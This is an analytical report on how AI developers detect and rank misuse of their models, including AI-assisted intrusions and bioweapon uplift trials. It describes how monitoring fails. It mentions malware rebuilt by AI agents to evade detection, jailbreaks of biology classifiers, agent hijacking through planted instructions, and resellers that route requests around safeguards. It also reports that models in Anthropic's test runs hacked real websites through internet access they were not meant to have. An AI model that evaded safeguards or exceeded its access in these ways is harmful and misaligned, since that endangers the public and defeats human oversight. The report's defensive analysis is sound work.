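By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated worked in the same way. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly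 all the work.

Google's investigators saw similar activity from the victims' side. In May 2026, Google reported attack code for a previously unknown software flaw, the first such code it believed somebody had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. CyberInsider describes a later Google finding that a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on cleaning up after intrusions that agents run at machine speed. Google's reports therefore add to Anthropic's evidence of a shift towards autonomous attacks, although the exact rise from 33% to 56% still rests on Anthropic's detection alone.

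However, how autonomously an AI acted is a poor measure of how severe an attack was. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported in September, a human directed every step. Humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. None of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack. AI mainly made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, so targets that used to be too small to bother with became worth attacking. Many such attacks could eventually add up to great damage, which a ranking based only on the worst single attack would miss.

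Anthropic's two publications seem to conflict on how far the shift has gone. In the September report, AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the hacking operations, while in the June study only 6.5% of accounts used AI to move through a network. Some of the difference may be due to growth after the study ended in March. Much of it probably comes from selection, because Anthropic chose the September cases as its most notable and novel and states that they are not typical. The June figures are therefore a better starting point for learning what most attackers do.

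### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's recent reports give a very different impression of which misuse matters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, contains eight case studies: three on scams, one on "virtual targeting" and four on covert influence. None is about network intrusion. OpenAI published much of what followed as separate posts on single topics. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes bans on fraudsters in the Cambodian town of Poipet. At the end of September, OpenAI added a case of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

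OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI named neither the outlets nor the people responsible, so the case is hard for outsiders to check. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for. These researchers seem to have written much of the centre's material without AI.

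OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. This admission is useful for setting priorities because it concerns uplift, or how much the model helped. The harm may be real, but better safeguards on ChatGPT would remove only the part that depended on ChatGPT.

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models as well as other firms' tools. CyberInsider reports that the September edition drew on Google's tracking of attackers, its platform defences and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant's investigators start from a victim's network, so they can find an attack whichever model the attacker used, but they often lack the conversation in which the attacker asked the model for help. This may be why Google could say only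 that it believed AI had produced the attack code it found in May.

In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on a method of theft through hotel wifi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic described the same method as part of the Russian espionage operation and added details of how the group had used Claude, which Anthropic was well placed to know as the model's operator. Because neither company had to take the other's word for the basic method, this is one of the better-supported cases in the September report.

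A safeguards team that read only OpenAI's October report would put influence operations first, and one that read only Google's tracker would put hacking first. Some of the difference may reflect how people misuse ChatGPT and Gemini, but it also reflects what each company's investigators specialise in and find worth writing about.

Adding the reports together can also count the same people twice. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI found signs linking the Latin American campaign to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly succeeded the Wagner Group's influence operations. Anthropic also linked the radio propagandist it reported in Bangui to Politology. A tally would show two operations on two models, although one organisation may have run both.

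### Correcting for what the reports leave out

Investigators write up cases that other investigators will find interesting. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that stood out for its elaborate construction but apparently reached few people. A thousand people who each ask for help with a crude phishing email may do more harm than the think tank and never appear in a case study. Published cases can show that a form of abuse exists and how it works, but broader samples like the 832 accounts, or fraud complaints and other records kept by victims, are better sources for how often it occurs. If no such data exist, a ranking should list the frequency as unknown.

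Companies also have an interest in how these reports make them look. Google published its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that promotes its own defence product. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and mentions the safeguards that limit such use. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so it was available for less than a third of the period the report covers, and attackers may have preferred models that refused fewer of their requests.

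Outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts, so the strongest support for a developer's report is independent confirmation. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked company brochure to describe a surveillance product that closely matched one Anthropic's investigators later saw a customer building with Claude. Admissions that embarrass a developer also deserve more trust than claims that make it look good. Anthropic gains little by reporting that Claude helped one person hack 14 organisations, whereas a claim that the company stopped an operation in time is good publicity and hard to check.

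When a company reports more abuse than last year, the increase may partly reflect changes in how it finds and investigates abuse. A new classifier can uncover abuse that was already happening, and a larger team can investigate accounts that it would previously have simply banned. The most informative comparison applies the same detection method to stored conversations from both periods. Without that comparison, readers can use the calculation above to work out how much detection would have had to improve to explain a reported change in shares, and then judge whether that improvement is believable.

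Developers have no records of what people do with downloaded models. If a contract forbids storing conversations, a classifier might still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can hardly reconstruct a campaign that lasted weeks. Both gaps in the records hide skilled and careful abusers more than careless ones, because running a downloaded model takes effort and getting a business contract takes some planning.

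Even on hosted models, attackers can make their activity look like someone else's. The activist who broke into European political organisations spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Some people thought they were buying cheap access to Claude, but the reseller secretly sent their requests to another model. Anthropic's records would not include what those customers did with the other model.

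OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian influence operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos. Each developer may then judge the part it sees to be minor, even if the whole operation is serious.

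The best available correction is to compare developers' reports with investigations that start with victims, such as Mandiant's, and look for attacks that appear only in the investigations. If investigators keep finding AI-assisted break-ins that match no account on any hosted model, much of the abuse has probably moved to where developers can't see it.

This matters most when a team decides whether a safeguard has worked. Suppose a developer bans 400 malware writers in one year, introduces a stricter classifier, and bans 200 the next. Half of the original 400 may have given up, or they may equally have moved to a downloaded model. If they moved, the company's product is safer but the victims are no better off. The developer's count is the same in both cases.

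John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, believes that every attacker now uses AI to some extent and has gained from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If Hultquist is right, the number of attacks that involve AI will soon be nearly the same as the total number of attacks. A team will learn more by asking which attacks would have failed without the model.

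## Estimating harms that have not happened

The incident databases and developers' misuse reports record no epidemic started with the help of AI. A team can still rank this risk by estimating it in steps. It names an actor and an outcome, divides the path between them into stages, and finds the stages where a model could help. It then tests how much the model helps, converts the result into added probability, multiplies by the loss, and states a range. Biological weapons are a good example because companies, think tanks and forecasters have published figures on them.

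### Naming the actor and the outcome

"AI-enabled bioweapons" is too vague to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), narrows it to one scenario. In that scenario, one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that leads to more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

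The frequency and severity used to estimate expected harm must describe the same kind of event. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. A team that combined the frequency of those attacks with the death toll of COVID-19 would enormously overstate the expected harm.

How much difference a model can make also depends on the actor. Righetti picked lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to change the outcome. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, points out that states and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but that even a small improvement could matter more for them. An estimate for lone actors therefore covers only part of the biological risk, and Righetti suggests treating it as a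 lower bound.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) splits the problem in a similar way. One threat model covers people with basic technical training who make a known chemical or biological weapon, and another covers better-resourced teams that develop a new one. Within the first, the company gives biological agents that could cause a pandemic priority over chemical weapons.

The report argues that a pandemic could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people try to cause one. It cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. It adds that AI could supply the knowledge and skill that would-be attackers now lack, so more of the harm would be attributable to the model. Chemical attackers, by contrast, would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and the authorities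 could detect them before then.

This last reason concerns whether a developer could learn from earlier incidents, more than how severe the worst case is. A series of chemical attacks would create a record that a developer could respond to as it grew, but with a pandemic agent, the first recorded incident might be the catastrophe.

### Dividing the path into stages

Righetti calculates the yearly probability of an epidemic from five quantities:

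people of a given type × share able to make the virus × share who avoid being caught or stopped × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic

The calculation covers about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. Adding the probabilities for the three groups gives the total probability. Multiplying that total by a sixth quantity, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes hold, gives the expected harm.

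A model can help at only some of these stages. Righetti imagines a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. In this scenario, the share of bachelor's graduates able to make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and the share of biology PhDs from 20% to 40%. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic stays at 20%, because the AI does not help anyone find a more dangerous virus.

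Righetti also assumes that twice as many people without a doctorate would try. This is a judgment about motivation, and researchers cannot check it by testing a model.

The stages help a team choose a safeguard as well as estimate the harm. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need guidance over weeks or months and dozens of queries. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on any question in the field without making the answers worse, and less about those that work only briefly or degrade the answers. It admits that it could be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

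Whether the safeguard works is another stage to estimate, and it needs its own evidence. In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because of its classifiers. Its next risk report, in August, disclosed a gap in classifier coverage that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised the rating, though not above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threat had not changed, but Anthropic had overestimated how much of its traffic the safeguard covered.

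### Testing whether a model helps people plan

The cheapest way to evaluate a model's capabilities is to ask it questions. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score like that shows that the model has knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge.

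An uplift trial comes closer to measuring potential harm by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic's February report describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the internet group 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which was below the threshold of 2.8 for strong safeguards. Every plan contained critical failures.

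Opus 4 was below the threshold, but Anthropic applied the strong safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Opus 4 scored 63% with a margin of error of 13 points, so its true score could have been as high as 76%, above the 70% required for a ratio of 2.8. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% with a margin of 11 points, which puts the top of its range at 53%, and it kept the basic safeguards. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, also judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 did not improve enough to increase harm.

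Planning a weapon is much easier than making one, and the 2.53 is only a ratio of rubric points for written plans. Since every plan had critical failures, a plan that scored 63% might fail as completely as one that scored 25%. A team that multiplied the probability of an attack by 2.53 would be assuming that the chance of success rises in proportion to a plan's score.

Anthropic gives three reasons why it cannot estimate from its test results how much a model would help attackers in the real world. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how needed to put theory into practice. The company also has to test stand-ins for the dangerous tasks because it cannot ask people to perform the real ones.

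Outside critics also say that the quality of the tests is hard to judge. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that developers often reveal little about their methods and that their tests arguably miss important physical obstacles. In a review of Anthropic's later model Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objected that the human evaluations behind one judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons.

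The February figures were also old by the time they appeared. Anthropic saves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result can determine which safeguards a model gets. It did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, which received strong safeguards because it matched or beat Opus 4 on automated tests. Anthropic later judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

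### Testing beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their nonprofit, Active Site, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without instructions or human help, they attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers.

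Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even if they did not finish.

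In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. On three of four question sets, they even beat experts who had no AI. A team that relied on this study alone would expect AI to help far more than it helped Active Site's participants. The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 supports the September review's advice against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study.

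The laboratory trial lowers the estimate for mid-2025 models, but by less than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% range for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 2.62 times that rate, or from 1.6% to 17%. At the top of the range, AI would have enabled another 10% of participants to finish, the same increase that Righetti assumes for science graduates in the dangerous scenario. The trial makes an effect that large unlikely but does not quite rule it out.

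Smaller laboratory studies are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic study with eight participants that showed no evidence of uplift and a pilot whose results favoured AI, though its ten participants were too few to be informative.

Newer work challenges the usual explanation for the low success rates, that beginners lacked hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a reanalysis of the participants' chats and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at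 the bench may have been as high as 41%. Many had failed earlier, at a step they could have done on a computer, and the models had often given them wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

This is a reason to raise the estimate for current models, though nobody knows by how much. With better advice, more people would have reached the stage of lab work, but some of them would then have failed at it.

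Experts still disagree about how hard the bench work is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak, who work at SecureBio, argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to refer to very different skills. Beginners can learn many manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires manual skill, but hardly anybody completed all three core tasks.

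Automation could also make hands-on skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a routine procedure on a laboratory robot. An attacker would still need access to one, so this changes the estimate more for people in well-equipped laboratories than for those working at home.

Laboratory trials are too slow to provide timely warning. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them.

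### Turning a test result into a probability

Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result that would cause concern and works out what it would imply. If a randomized trial found that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try than biology PhDs.

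The central estimate for deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million. The study reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI and 14,000 with it. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.15% and 1.0% would give higher figures, 3,750 and 25,000, but Righetti's are medians from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range of possible values.

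Those ranges are very wide. In the scenario with AI, the 90% interval is 0.15% to 13% for the annual probability and 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the study and gave their own estimates, with medians of 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 8,000 with it.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict Active Site's results before it published them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% among all participants, and 0.2%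 among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results.

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much their estimates would rise if AI reached certain capabilities. The table compares the resulting median forecasts with Righetti's.

| Source | Assumed result | Yearly probability without it | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 10 points more science graduates able to make a virus, plus satisfactory attack plans | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 points |
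| Reviewers of Righetti | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices finish the core tasks with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI reaches certain capabilities | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |

The increases differ less than the ratios, which range from about two to seven. This is partly because the surveys cover all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, so their starting figures include events that an AI that coaches lone attackers would hardly affect. The increase is more useful than the ratio for ranking a safeguard.

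The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All four rows are based on judgments about an event that has never happened, made by people who have read much of the same research. Before the trial, the middle half of estimates from Parry and colleagues' forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Every figure in the "with it" column is conditional on a result that no published laboratory trial has yet found.

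### When other tools already exist

An attacker who cannot use one model may turn to another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a test designed around this possibility. The company compared how much a pre-release version of its Beam model and another developer's model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The grading rubric listed 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the study was small and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant.

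A comparison like this measures the risk a new model adds, which can be close to zero even when the total risk is high. Suppose that one unprotected model with the abilities in Righetti's scenario raises the yearly probability from 0.15% to 1.0%. A second or third model of equal ability then adds almost nothing. Each of the three developers can correctly argue that removing its own model would change almost nothing, but the yearly probability remains 0.85 percentage points higher. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by assessing both the risk its models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February it gave both the same rating.

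Marginal risk therefore affects how much one company's safeguard can achieve. If three models are equally capable, a classifier on one of them prevents little harm while the other two are unprotected. It prevents a lot if that model is clearly better than anything else an attacker could get, at least until others catch up. The model also has to be compared with its alternatives at the stage of the attacker's work where it helps, because a search engine may be as good as a chatbot for finding a document but much worse for working out why an experiment failed.

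### Which objections lower the estimate

A team can account for some objections by lowering its estimate. Suppose it starts with Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year. Its model has passed only tests of planning, not of laboratory work, so the team puts the chance that the model gives the assumed level of laboratory help at 20%. That reduces the estimate to 2,400. The team then judges that only a quarter of the remaining risk depends on its own model, since attackers could otherwise use something equally good. That leaves 600. A classifier that would stop four in five of those attacks would prevent 480 expected deaths a year. The percentages are invented, but each represents one objection, and a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

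The objections about proxies and hands-on skill are different because they could mean the estimate is either too high or too low. A proxy task may be easier or harder than the real one. If experts disagree about how much skill an attacker needs, either the sceptics or SecureBio may be right. Unless a team has a reason to favour one side, these objections should widen the range without moving its centre.

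The claim that a long chain of guesses can yield any answer is partly right. If an estimate multiplies six quantities, and all six are three times too high or all six are three times too low, the result is off by a factor of 729. But independent errors partly cancel. If each quantity's 90% range extends a factor of three either way, the result's 90% range extends about a factor of 15 either way, which is close to the width of Righetti's interval. Errors that share a cause do not cancel like this. Someone who underrates how much hands-on skill matters will probably overestimate the success rate for PhDs, graduates and everyone else.

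A wider range can also raise the expected harm. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths is the median of the simulated results, but expected harm is their average, which a few enormous results pull up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities calculated by multiplying several factors, the interval from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies an average of nearly 60,000, about four times the median. Arguing that the estimate is too uncertain to use may therefore imply a higher expected harm, which would support prioritizing safeguards by severity.

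That larger number depends mostly on the extreme end of the range, where there is the least evidence. A team should report the median, the average and the interval, and check whether the failure mode ranks the same at both ends of the interval. If it does, a more precise estimate would not change the decision; otherwise, the team should find out which quantity affects the result most. Another trial can reduce uncertainty about the share of people able to do the laboratory work, but testing a model cannot show how many would try. Righetti had to rely on past cases and expert judgment for that estimate.

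## Deciding what it means when no abuse has been seen

A lack of observed abuse is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone would have noticed the abuse if it had happened, so it can be strong evidence for one failure mode and almost none for another. An exploitation-led team takes the absence of any AI-assisted epidemic as a reason to rank biology low, and a severity-led team tends to ignore it, but neither response is right in general.

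### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious attempt to misuse its model is under way. Its investigators look and find nothing. If d is the detection probability, the chance that an attempt is under way anyway is

0.10 × (1 − d) / [0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90]

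The numerator is the chance that an attempt exists and the investigators missed it. The denominator adds the 90% chance that there was nothing to find. The estimate falls from 10% to 1.1% if d is 90%, and to 5.3% if d is 50%. If d is 5%, it falls only to 9.5%, and the team has learned almost nothing from the search.

People who disagree about the starting figure can still use the formula. With a 50% chance of detection, seeing no abuse halves the odds for each of them, so someone who began at 1% ends at 0.5%, and someone who began at 30% ends at about 18%.

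Six independent monthly searches that find nothing, each with a 50% chance of detecting an attempt, would lower the 10% estimate to about 0.2%. But if there is a 20% chance that the attempt uses a route the monitoring does not cover, the same six searches lower the estimate only to 2.3%, and further searches cannot bring it below about 2.2%. At that point the team would learn more by looking for gaps in its monitoring than by repeating the same search.

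A team can measure detection probability by planting known cases and counting how many its monitors catch. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), discusses Anthropic's tests of the monitors that watch its own models for misbehaviour. One filtering stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

Anthropic's search for jailbreaks shows that a lack of reports can be strong or weak evidence that none exist. In February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak, one that works on any question in a field, for the stronger biology classifiers it had launched in May 2025. Somebody would probably have noticed one, because Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public only if a simple web search finds it. A lack of reports about private jailbreaks is much weaker evidence. Contractors who monitor hidden forums found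 none, but Anthropic admitted that they may not have got into the right forums. More than a hundred people a month were also trying to break the classifiers for bounties of up to $45,000, and some succeeded. The bounty hunters evidently miss some jailbreaks, because thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other channels.

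The absence of observed abuse is stronger evidence when many people have a motive to try. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent for weapons work by planting instructions in material the agent reads. It argues that if this worked reliably, criminals would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody seems to have found a significant operation of that kind. The argument is clever because far more people want free computing than want to build weapons. However, criminals already get free access to models with stolen keys, so they may never have needed to hijack agents.

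### How long a quiet record has to last

The rule of three is a quick way to estimate which rates of abuse can be ruled out when none has been observed. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not happening in n trials, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if p were any higher, n trials without the event would be unlikely.

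The same rule works for events per year. Three years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about one a year, so they cannot rule out an average of one every year. This assumes that people notice every catastrophe. If they notice half, the bound rises to two a year, and if they notice 5%, it rises to 20.

No realistic record is long enough to establish how likely a rare catastrophe is. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's highest estimate for an attack with a new and unprecedentedly dangerous weapon is about 2% a decade, or 0.2% a year, and considers this too low. A decade without such an attack would be consistent with both views. It would take 1,500 years without one to establish from the record alone that the rate was below 0.2% a year.

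Each more capable model makes earlier periods without observed abuse less informative. Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it cannot give the same assurance about today's models. Seeing no abuse in 2025 therefore tells us little about what such a user could do now. By early December, Fable 5 had been available for only about half a year. Even with perfect detection, seeing no abuse in half a year gives an upper bound of six events a year.

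The restart is only partial because the older record still contains information about how many people want to try. If a new model made each attempt five times as likely to succeed and nobody's motives changed, an earlier upper bound of one event a year would rise to five.

The first attack may also come long after a model makes it possible. thezvi argues that very few people want to cause a pandemic and that most people with such a wish never act on it, so probably nobody will try until well after models have made it feasible for some of them. If so, a team should expect to see no attacks in the first years after a seemingly dangerous capability arrives, whether or not the danger is real.

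### Four reasons for a quiet record

A record of abuse can be empty because nobody tried, because attempts failed, because a safeguard worked, or because nobody looked. Each explanation affects a ranking of safeguards differently.

If no abuse has been seen because nobody tried, a team has some reason to work on something else first. It is hard to establish that nobody tried, because that is a claim about people's intentions. The log of blocked requests is one of the better sources of evidence. If a working classifier blocks hardly anything suspicious, there is probably little demand for abuse, at least from people who ask openly.

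A failed attempt at abuse is a reason to raise the priority of safeguards against it. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A list of completed attacks would omit that test, but the group had the motive and the hardware, and a better model might supply the skill it lacked.

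If no abuse has been seen because a safeguard worked, that will last only as long as the safeguard stays in place. The incident databases leave out most blocked abuse, so a team has to check its own logs to tell whether a safeguard is the reason.

Sometimes no abuse has been seen because nobody looked. In 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, its models had internet access that they were not supposed to have. According to thezvi, models hacked real websites in three of these runs, and the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The office had asked Anthropic about unusual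 activity earlier that August, but Anthropic had not answered that question.

A company that monitors for abuse may still check very little of its traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misbehaviour by its own models all occurred in a category of traffic where one of its monitors samples 0.2%. If a monitor picks exchanges at random at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of sampling any part of an intrusion that takes a hundred exchanges. Even if it recognised every intrusion it sampled, finding none would lower a 10% estimate that such an intrusion had occurred only to 8.3%.

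### The biology cases of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases as evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists involved intended harm. They are working researchers whose projects could also lead to vaccines or drugs, and Anthropic withheld their names because publicity could endanger them.

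Ortutay (2026) went further in the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, writing that the company had blocked efforts by "bad actors". But in three of the five cases, Claude helped with little or no blocking.

In the first case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier stopped somebody from using Claude to write a grant application for research on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a count of successful misuse would have been zero. But the work was to take place at a military research institute, and the investigators kept looking. They found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists.

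After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's developer returned and changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. From then on, fewer blocked requests at Anthropic would have meant only that the questions were going elsewhere. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

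In the bird flu case, classifiers confined the researcher to weaker models. This limited how much Claude could help, but it did not end the project, and the research group probably had real virus samples.

The other three cases fell outside what the classifiers were built to block. A customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's function. Two other researchers worked on new venoms and toxins, but the classifiers target known weapons. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

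How Anthropic caught these three accounts affects what it means when no abuse has been seen elsewhere. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not offer its service, and it traced the orthopoxvirus account to proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. A scientist doing the same work from an ordinary account in a permitted country would have shown neither sign, and Anthropic might never have noticed.

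The chance of detecting abuse also depends on the abuser's skill. Anthropic observes that people who state a malicious purpose are usually not very sophisticated, while skilled ones can make each request look like medical work. The people making the requests may not know the purpose themselves. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Suppose, for example, that investigators would catch 90% of novices but 5% of professionals. Finding no abuse would then lower a 10% estimated probability of abuse to 1.1% for novices, but only to 9.5% for professionals.

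Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, without waiting for an alert, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. People outside the company could not have estimated that number from the absence of reported incidents.

These cases involve trained scientists, mostly in state-linked research, so they do little to change the estimate for lone attackers, the group Righetti modelled. Abuse by lone attackers has still not been observed, and this is somewhat more reassuring because the classifiers focus on the known weapons a novice would be most likely to ask about.

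### Eleven months without biological blocking

The reassurance depends on the classifiers running. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the contractors who talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. This traffic came to about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web, which quoted the company's August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

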